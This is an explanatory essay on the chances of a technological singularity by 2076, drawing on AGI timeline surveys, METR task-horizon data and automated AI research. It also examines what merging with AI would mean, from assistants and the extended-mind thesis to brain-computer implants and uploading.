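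The answer also depends on the other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. If research effort has also grown faster than they assume, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests, the threshold rises again. There are no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI for research, and the companies could settle part of the question by publishing those figures.

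The best available estimate is that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but the margin of error is wide enough that it might be. The 9 per cent is an average since February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

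If runaway growth begins, they think it is more likely to be narrow at first. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics, and those abilities may be enough to keep algorithms improving. Broader abilities could lag, especially where data are scarce or results take a long time to verify. AI could then meet the test for self-sustaining acceleration while brain surgery and the study of living neurons continued at roughly their present pace.

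## Could that happen within fifty years?

A singularity by 2076 would require somebody to build AGI and a runaway acceleration to follow, both by that date. Forecasters have published dozens of dates for AGI but few probabilities for what comes afterwards, so estimates of the second step are much less reliable than estimates of the first.

### When do forecasters expect AGI?

One of the most detailed answers comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. For this survey, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.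 The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The institute then asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert said 80 per cent. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80 per cent and a median year of 2047.

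AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, researchers gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042. This means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. But when researchers in the latest survey were asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, the date was 2098.

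The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that became known in 2025 for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

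Other estimates fall in between. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, puts the central estimates from prediction markets and from models of computing power in the 2030s. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AGI a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs.

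### Why the answers are so far apart

The gap between 2042 and 2098 comes from a single survey, so differences between groups of experts can't explain it. It is also hard to defend logically, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that the later date includes the time businesses need to adopt the technology. But the question, which also appeared in the 2023 round that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports, asked when occupations would become *automatable*, which is about capability. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Quoting only 2042 means choosing the wording that gives the earlier date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts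 of AI timelines?*, which reanalyses the 2023 answers, recommends combining the two questions and showing how widely individual answers vary.

Forecasts about AGI depend on how the term is defined, and definitions vary. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That is much easier to meet than a definition that requires beating the 90th percentile in every office job. The Forecasting Research Institute is not quite consistent either, because a footnote to its results describes AGI as AI that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Some panellists may have had that stricter test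 in mind.

The survey's dates also depend on who answered. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Only 10 per cent replied, and the final sample was 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading AI companies publish less at these venues than they used to, so the survey probably under-represents them, which may make its dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff. The staff see unreleased models, but they also work for firms that profit from high expectations.

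Experts within each group also disagree. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the institute's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five kinds of forecaster and concludes that all have shortened their estimates in recent years and none seems especially reliable.

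### What does a median year of 2050 mean?

It is easy to misread the institute's result as an even chance of AGI by 2050. The even chance applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80 per cent. The overall probability is therefore

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40 per cent by 2050.

The same calculation gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. Interpolating in a straight line between 60 per cent in 2065 and 80 per cent in 2100 gives about 66 per cent by 2076.

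These figures are only a rough guide, because the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median date may be different people. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40 per cent, but the median of the panellists' own forecasts is 20 per cent. If the people most confident of AGI also expected it soonest, the same person would be in the middle of every column, and multiplying the medians would give the exact median forecast. The institute's panel may well be closer to that case, but confirming that would require the individual answers.

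### The evidence for short dates

Forecasters who expect AGI soon have relied heavily on a measure from the evaluation group METR. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the method. Ordinary tests are useful for only a few years, because AI systems soon get nearly everything right. METR therefore combined several sets of tasks, which take a person anywhere from a second to a working day, and measured each task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

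This horizon has grown exponentially. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that it was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, revising their earlier assumption of 5.5. In Kokotajlo's own forecast at the time, AI would need an 80 per cent horizon of about one year of human work before it could replace a company's software engineers. In May 2026, METR put the 80 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take a little over nine more doublings. That would happen in mid-2029 at four months per doubling, or in the second half of 2030 at 5.5 months, so the precise rate hardly matters for a forecast to 2076.

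It matters much more whether the measure is evidence about AGI at all. A model can still fail often at tasks as long as its horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The margin of error was so wide that the upper limit exceeded 20 hours. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) conceded "huge weaknesses" in using the trend to predict when coding will be automated. Nobody knows how long a horizon would be needed, or whether any finite one would be enough, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether the growth will become faster than exponential.

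METR's tasks also come mainly from software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. Experienced workers judged the results. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 models will complete most such tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time. This supports the view that progress extends beyond software. But a minimally sufficient standard is well short of beating the 90th percentile, and many jobs include work that cannot be reduced to text.

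The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has so far underestimated progress on this measure. In spring 2026 its median expert predicted that the longest 80 per cent horizon would rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Mythos result almost matched that figure before the survey closed.

### What changed in November

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.

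The size of the acceleration is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible, and that it attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but has little confidence in that figure. The underlying index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to rely unusually heavily on METR's judgement.

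This report was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's new dates. Lifland and colleagues estimated from it that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the probability of such a figure for November was below 4 per cent. They then reran their model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI had accelerated progress by that much. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

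When an event happens that a model gave less than a one in 25 chance, the world may have taken an unlikely path, or the model may be wrong. Keeping only the matching futures accounts for the first possibility but not the second. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusions. The simpler methods provide little independent support because several also use Anthropic's data. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepted the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

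The group's dates have also moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a commentary on a Japanese technology site, gives that version's central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. Less than a year later, the group expected the superhuman researcher in 2027. These shifts matter enormously to a company planning its next two years, but less on a fifty-year horizon, because even the later dates fall four decades before 2076. The more important question for 2076 is whether AGI will take far longer than anyone in this group expects, and a doubled pace at one company in 2026 makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

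### Does AGI mean a singularity?

The Forecasting Research Institute would count a system as AGI even if it cost five times as much as the professional it outperformed. Such a system might change little at first, since many employers would not pay the difference. Even cheap AGI would take time to spread. Alexander gives only a 25 per cent chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90 per cent of them, and a 50 per cent chance that it will within ten.

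Surveys have long treated the two steps separately. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, experts gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later (Müller and Bostrom, 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). In the Cybernews poll, only 5.9 per cent of researchers said that superintelligence exists, about a quarter of the share who said that AGI does.

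AI Impacts has asked about the explosion directly in surveys, and Katja Grace and colleagues published the first results in 2017. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that the world's technology would improve explosively in the same period. In the 2022 round, the median chance of a dramatic acceleration in technological progress, such as a tenfold one, within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence was 80 per cent.

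Researchers in the surveys also assessed a modern version of Good's argument, which says that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016 and 2022, roughly half of the respondents gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had 2,778 respondents, repeated the question and found a similar result.

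Newer estimates don't settle the question either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI progress in the next few years would fit six years of advances into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 per cent and superforecasters 8 per cent. The estimate, presumably the superforecasters', rose to 18 per cent in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, built a model of AI research in which a self-sustaining acceleration requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to do more with each unit of computing power on the tasks it already has. With values drawn from recent progress, the acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations. AI was probably taking over tasks fast enough, but its efficiency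 gains could fall just above or just below what was needed.

### A range for 2076

The probability of a singularity by 2076 is roughly

P(AGI by 2076) × P(singularity by 2076, given AGI by then).

This leaves out a singularity without AGI. AI might automate AI research before it can do every office job, but a feedback loop strong enough to cause a singularity would probably soon produce AGI.

| View | AGI by 2076 | Singularity by 2076, given AGI | Singularity by 2076 |
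|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Middle | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| Fast | 95% | 80% | 76% |

The cautious view uses the survey question about occupations, which puts the even chance in 2098. The figure for 2076 must therefore be below 50 per cent, and 40 is a guess. The 20 per cent is close to the survey answers about rapid acceleration soon after AI reaches the human level. The middle view combines the interpolated figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel with an even chance of an explosion, which roughly matches both Tadepalli's simulations and the AI Impacts responses. The fast view assumes AGI is only years away, which leaves time for the thirty-year answer of 80 per cent to apply. The remaining 5 per cent allows for error or a ban lasting decades.

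None of the numbers in the middle column directly measures the chance of a singularity within fifty years. Tadepalli's acceleration could begin and then stall well short of a singularity, and the pilot study covered a threefold acceleration over a few years, a weaker event in a much shorter window. The probability of a singularity before 2076 is therefore somewhere between about 10 and 75 per cent, and one in three is a reasonable starting figure. The institute's panel answered before METR's November report, and the AI Impacts respondents answered almost two years before it, so the newest evidence is a reason to go higher than one in three.

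### Two worlds in one forecast

Each of these probabilities can serve as the weight in the earlier formula for fifty-year forecasts, which combines a forecast for a world with a singularity and a forecast for a world without one. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster thinks it 90 per cent likely that most adults will work for wages in 2076 if there is no singularity, and 30 per cent likely if there is one. The formula then gives 85 per cent on the cautious view, 70 per cent on the middle view and 44 per cent on the fast view. These results differ only because the three views give a singularity different probabilities.

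Forecasts of quantities are harder to average across scenarios than forecasts on yes-or-no questions. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that experts thought the fastest AI progress by 2030 could raise US economic growth to levels not seen since the Second World War. *How fast is AI going to develop?* (Klement) adds that, outside the AI industry, the economists, superforecasters and members of the public in that survey still expected no more than 4 per cent a year. Over fifty years, an economy grows to 2.7 times its size at 2 per cent a year and to 7.1 times at 4 per cent. If the faster scenario gets a one-in-three weight, the average is about 4.2 times, which is not the fifty-year result in either scenario.

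Growth of 4 per cent a year is also a modest guess for a singularity, since the survey asked only about rapid AI progress by 2030. If the faster world grew at 10 per cent a year, its economy would be 117 times as large after fifty years, and the average would rise to about 41 times. Nearly all of that average would come from the world the forecaster knows least about, so giving the two figures separately, each with its probability, is more informative.

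## What would merging with AI consist of?

In the 2010 paper that contains his argument for superintelligence, Chalmers describes four possible outcomes for humans. They could die out (extinction); live apart from the machines, perhaps with one side inside a virtual world (isolation); share a world with the machines as their inferiors (inferiority); or become superintelligent themselves, as in the merger scenario (integration).

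Chalmers prefers integration, mostly because he dislikes the alternatives. Extinction is plainly against people's interests. Isolation would be like living in a country that cuts itself off from everyone else's discoveries. Inferiority may be unworkable, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and he thinks it would make human lives much less significant. He grants that inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still rather be their peer.

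These reasons to want integration don't make it more likely. The four outcomes could also occur together, with some people integrating while others remain inferiors. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, expects such a split, with billionaires uploading themselves and leaving everyone else behind. Chalmers also sets a high standard for integration. Someone with a slightly better memory, or a quicker way to consult a machine, would still be an inferior in his sense. So it matters which kind of merging a forecaster means, since the kinds range from using a chatbot to having no biological brain.

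### Assistants and the extended mind

The loosest kind of merging needs no surgery, because the person communicates with an AI assistant only by typing, speaking, reading and listening. The assistant gives the person access to far more knowledge than anyone could memorise, and can do much of their drafting, calculating and planning.

The best argument for calling this a merger comes from *The Extended Mind*, in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argue that part of a person's mind can be outside the body. In their main example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he carries everywhere and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Because the notebook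 does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also had the belief before he looked, and that the notebook is part of his mind.

In "The Extended Mind", Andy Clark and David Chalmers rely on what philosophers call the parity principle. It holds that if a process outside the head would readily count as thinking were it inside the head, then it is part of the person's thinking. A sceptic can reply that this begs the question, because location might be part of what makes a process count as thinking. Clark was more convinced of the thesis than Chalmers was, according to a note under the title that says their names are listed in order of how strongly they believed it.

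Under this thesis, Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because of how he uses it, so not every reference book would qualify. He always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he reads there without checking. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, although Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last condition is necessary. They don't claim the notebook is conscious, and they treat its being slower than memory as a difference of degree.

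By these conditions, a phone full of someone's own notes and appointments qualifies about as well as Otto's notebook. An assistant that composes a new answer fits less well, because the user has never accepted that answer before and often has good reason to check it. It is more like another thinker than a notebook. Clark and Chalmers saw no objection in principle to one person's mind extending into another's, as when someone relies on a partner's memory, so they might well include a trusted assistant. But by this reasoning, Otto had already merged with a pencil-and-paper notebook in 1998, so we can't use the extended mind to show that AI has started something new.

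### A link to the brain

A brain-computer interface bypasses the fingers, the screen or both. In an implant that reads from the brain, electrodes detect the activity of nearby neurons and pass the signals to a computer. A program trained on that person's neural patterns infers the movement or word they intended, then moves a cursor or produces synthetic speech. C5N's *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial* reports that in 2026 researchers enabled people with paralysis to control an avatar that speaks and gestures at the same time. A device that writes to the brain stimulates neurons so that the person sees or feels something.

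Kurzweil now advises Subsense, a company that hopes to stimulate neurons in chosen areas of the brain and read their activity without surgery. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would then control the particles inside the brain. The company is still experimenting on mice. Kurzweil is interested in speed because he regards the smartphone as a barrier between people and the power of AI.

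Which part of the brain a device reaches matters more than whether it sits inside the skull. A link to the areas that handle movement and vision acts as a fast keyboard and a private screen, so the person still has to put a question into words and understand the answer. A link to the areas that handle memory and abstract thought might make the answer feel like something the person had remembered. According to C5N, today's implants help patients regain lost abilities and don't make healthy people more intelligent.

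### Kurzweil's extra neocortex

Kurzweil wants the link to reach abstract thought, and his theory of the neocortex explains how it could. The neocortex is the outer part of the brain. It evolved with mammals and makes up about 80 per cent of the human brain. In Fortune's interview *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he described the neocortex as about 300 million copies of one module, each with roughly 100 neurons. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and the modules form a hierarchy. In reading, for example, modules at the bottom might recognise the strokes of a letter, those above them letters and words, and those much higher up a joke. Kurzweil acknowledged that much of neuroscience instead assumes that different regions run different algorithms.

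If he is right, a brain could think more abstract thoughts simply by adding more levels. He has described the steps in several places:

1. In the 2030s, robots the size of molecules enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery (MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*).
2. The robots connect the top layers of the neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud (Engadget's *Hitting the Books*).
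3. The artificial neurons act as extra layers, which make possible more complex and abstract thought than a brain can manage alone.
4. The artificial part keeps growing. As Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, has it, this part will already have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the connection arrives, and by 2045 the whole mind will have grown "many millions-fold".

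The person could then borrow brainpower when needed. In a talk covered by CRN's *Need More Brainpower?*, Kurzweil said that he has 300 million modules, but that the cloud could supply a billion if he needed them for a few seconds, and that people would read books and learn languages faster. Miles reports that he told another audience that people would receive emails and photos directly in the brain and back up their memories. They would also be able to picture objects in 11 dimensions, and would not know whether a thought came from the biological or the computational part of their mind (Jefferson Public Radio (2025)).

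Even if the robots worked perfectly, this account would have gaps, including how borrowed modules acquire knowledge. On Kurzweil's theory, modules have to learn their patterns, and each person's hierarchy grows out of that person's own thoughts. A module borrowed for a few seconds has no time to learn, so it must already contain knowledge from the same person's earlier use or from an AI's training. If the knowledge comes from an AI, the person is receiving the AI's ideas very quickly, which is closer to consulting an assistant than to having a bigger brain.

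The examples are also much more modest than the totals. A billion modules is only a little more than three times the brain's 300 million. A millionfold increase would mean 300 trillion, and the biological brain would then supply about a millionth of the capacity. Kurzweil accepts this, and said in WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain* that the nonbiological part would come to predominate. But he also uses a millionfold increase in computing power and a millionfold increase in intelligence interchangeably. Thorstad's examples give reason to doubt that one would bring the other, because in them exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance.

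Another problem is that neurons are much slower than digital hardware. Kurzweil puts neurons at several hundred cycles per second and digital technology at several billion, a ratio of roughly ten million. If every thought has to pass through the biological part, the hybrid can't think much faster than a brain. If most thoughts bypass it, the biological person mainly receives the results of thinking done elsewhere. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, a reprinted part of his earlier paper, concludes that people who want to match nonbiological systems in the long run will probably have to give up their biological core.

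### Replacing or copying the brain

One way to give up the biological brain is to replace it gradually. In Chalmers's version, a tiny device enters the brain and attaches to a single neuron. It learns how the neuron behaves and which other neurons it connects to. Once the device can simulate the neuron well enough, it takes over the neuron's work, and the process repeats until no original neurons remain. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so if a device needed a day for each, replacing them all within a year would take about 236 million devices working at once.

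A perfect replacement would give the person no new abilities, because each artificial part would do exactly what the old part did. The gains would come afterwards, when engineers sped up the artificial parts, added memory or connected them to an AI. Speeding up only half of the brain might achieve little, since that half would often have to wait for the other.

The artificial parts could stay inside the skull, or the devices could send their work by radio to a computer elsewhere. When a computer has taken over all the processing, the person has become an upload, so Chalmers also calls this process gradual uploading. He describes two other forms:

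- In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and examine it layer by layer. They record the neurons, other relevant components and the connections between them, and then load the data into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. Many people expect this form to become feasible first.
- In nondestructive uploading, a scanner records the same information while the brain stays intact. It would need to capture the activity of individual neurons and of the connections between them. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that no such technology was on the horizon.

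According to Torres, Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies. An upload could live in a virtual world or control a robot body, and with enough computing power it could run faster than a brain. Its owner could copy it or back it up. Torres adds that uploads could share memories so easily that the boundaries between individuals would blur. Torres also says uploads would never age because software is immortal. That last claim is too strong, since software runs only as long as somebody maintains the computer and pays for the electricity.

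Kurzweil often moves from the cloud link to uploading without noting the change. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* quotes him looking forward to a time when "our brains are backed up on a more advanced digital substrate". Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* asks who a person would be if a newly made body could restore an identity partly stored in the cloud. But a link that adds artificial neurons doesn't back up the biological ones. To back up a lifetime of memories, a machine would have to read them out of the living brain, which is most of what nondestructive uploading requires.

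Replacement and uploading both put a human mind into a new material without joining it to an AI, and the mind could remain as limited as before. Chalmers describes integration by this route as emulation followed by enhancement. Merging with AI would be part of the enhancement.

Another form of uploading, which Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading, rebuilds a mind from records without examining the brain. Kurzweil expects that by the end of this decade a person's messages, photos, videos and conversations will be enough to make a realistic simulation of them, which he calls "You 2" (Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*). The website for his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* lists "After Life" technology to reanimate the dead among the book's subjects.

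### Telling a merger from a tool

Four questions help to tell whether a person and an AI act as one thinker.

**How much information passes between a person and an AI?** Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. At that rate, a fast typist writing 80 words a minute produces about 8 bits a second, and someone reading 240 words a minute takes in about 24. Some 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the human brain. If each carried only one bit a second, the halves would exchange information about eight million times as fast as a reader takes it in. Nobody knows how much of this a single mind needs, but when surgeons cut those fibres to treat epilepsy, each half loses access to much of what the other sees.

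**Do they share memory?** In a merger, the person and the AI could each use what the other has stored without sending a request and interpreting a reply, just as people recall their own memories without having to ask themselves in words.

When a person uses AI as a tool, they use it to pursue their own goals. If the two merged, they would form a single thinker with one set of goals that both parts served. If the AI's goals, or those of the company running it, determined what the person wanted, the result would be closer to a takeover, no matter how fast the connection between the person and the AI was.

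One test of a merger is whether either part works without the other. Losing part of a merged mind would leave someone a different or damaged thinker, whereas losing a tool is an inconvenience. But dependence alone doesn't make a merger, since a heart patient may depend completely on a pacemaker without having merged minds with it.

The table applies these questions to five cases.

| Case | Information | Memory | Goals | Working alone | Result |
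|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with an AI assistant | A few words a second, through the senses | Separate | The person's, within limits the company sets | Both can | Tool, unless the extended-mind thesis is right |
| Patient with a speech implant | Intended words go out; little comes back | Separate | The patient's | The patient can think but not speak; the decoder has nothing to decode | Tool |
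| Person with half an artificial cortex | As much as between natural parts of the brain | Shared | One set | Neither half can work normally | Merger with a machine |
| Upload | All within one computer | One memory | The upload's | There is no second part | Copy or transfer of a mind |
| AI trained on a dead person's records | None, since the person is dead | Only what the records contain | Those that training gave it, or its operator's | The AI can | Imitation |

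The speech implant is the closest of these cases to everyday ideas of merging with a machine, but it still counts as a tool. It is a less clear-cut case because such systems often use a language model to choose the most likely word when the brain signals are ambiguous, so the software slightly influences what the patient appears to mean. If the software began to finish whole sentences, the question about goals would become harder to answer.

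The clearest case of merging is the person whose cortex is half artificial. That person has merged with AI in the full sense if the artificial half contains knowledge and skills from an AI's training as well as doing the work of the lost tissue. If it only does that work, it is a very advanced prosthesis.

People often picture uploading as the most extreme form of merging, but questions about merging hardly apply to an upload, because there are no longer two things to join. They would apply again if the upload were linked to a separate AI. An AI trained on a dead person's records is even further from a merger. It might talk exactly like the person without having any of the memories they never wrote down. Whether an upload or an AI of this kind could be the original person is a separate question.

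At first, Kurzweil's cloud link might be a tool that the person could switch off and hardly miss. Once it added thousands of times the brain's capacity, disconnecting might feel like a severe brain injury. By then, the person and the artificial neurons would plausibly be one thinker, provided they shared goals.

### Has the merge begun?

According to Torres's headline, the merge has already begun, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Kurzweil also thinks minds are starting to merge with machines. If one accepts the extended-mind thesis, this is true of the loosest kind of merging. Some patients have brain-computer interfaces, but none shares memory or thought with an AI. Nobody has a neocortex in the cloud, a half-artificial cortex or an uploaded mind.

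Kurzweil's own scheme supports the narrower reading. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, and his 2024 book places humanity in the fourth, in which people use technology to store and process information outside the brain, "from papyrus to hard drives". A chatbot on a phone belongs to this epoch because it also processes information outside the brain. In the fifth epoch, humans merge their thinking directly with digital technology through brain-computer interfaces.

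"Merging" is such a broad term that two people can agree about it while expecting quite different things. Torres quotes Altman as suggesting that it might begin with people becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" and that the "full-on-crazy version" is uploading brains into the cloud. Widespread chatbot use is not evidence that tiny robots can connect to neurons. The different kinds of merging also need not happen in a fixed order. Technicians might learn to upload preserved brains before any healthy person has a useful implant, or surgeons might replace damaged tissue for decades without anyone finding a way to copy a whole mind.

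A forecast that humans will merge with AI by 2076 therefore can't be scored until the forecaster specifies which kind of merging they mean. It has already come true under the loosest definition, but could fail under the strictest even if a billion people had implants. Kurzweil's forecast could be made testable by specifying that, by the end of 2045, at least a thousand healthy adults will have a two-way link to an AI that lets them recall facts they never learned without putting a question into words, and that they will lose this ability when the link is off. A forecast about uploading would need different conditions, such as how closely the upload must match the person's memories and behaviour, and who would test it.

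## How close is the technology for a merger?

As of December 2026, brain-computer implants serve people who cannot move or speak. Some work very well, but they do only part of what a merger would require. No healthy adult can use a brain-computer interface to retrieve a fact they never learned.

### How electrodes read neurons

A neuron signals by firing a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. A fine electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre of the neuron can detect the spike. A computer counts the spikes at every electrode, and a program called the decoder uses those counts to infer what the person intends.

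*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough test so far. The user was a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the area of his cortex that controls speech movements. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job.

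In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99 per cent of the words right. In everyday use, he rated only 53 per cent of his sentences as entirely correct without editing. These averaged about eleven words, so if the errors were independent, accuracy per word was nearer 94 per cent. Part of the difference comes from how he spoke. He found it less tiring to mouth words silently, which was faster but less accurate in tests.

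Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes an implant that lets users type by decoding their attempted finger movements. One of its two users reached 22 words a minute with errors in 1.6 per cent of words, about as accurate as an able-bodied typist. Some earlier systems were faster but made far more mistakes. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes one that used 253 electrodes on the surface of the brain and reached 78 words a minute, with a quarter of the words wrong. Surface electrodes measure the combined firing of many neurons, and according to *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, they may damage less tissue and be less affected when individual neurons are lost.

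Neuralink has the most patients. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the brain. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a summary of the company's announcements, reports 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. The threads retracted in the first patient's brain, but Neuralink says its corrections improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 patients and the device has caused no serious harm. These figures come from the company, which has an interest in reporting good results.

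The last column of the table uses Shannon's figure of about one bit per letter, which gives roughly one bit per second for every ten words a minute.

| System | People | Words per minute | Words wrong | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech implant, speaking aloud (Card and colleagues) | 1 | 31 | under 1% | 3 |
| Same implant, speaking silently | the same man | 50 | 3.5% | 5 |
| Typing implant (Brown University) | 2 | up to 22 | 1.6% | 2 |
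| Neuralink typing (Tesla Mag) | several | up to 40 | unpublished | 4 |
| Earlier surface implant (*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*) | 1 | 78 | 25% | under 8 |

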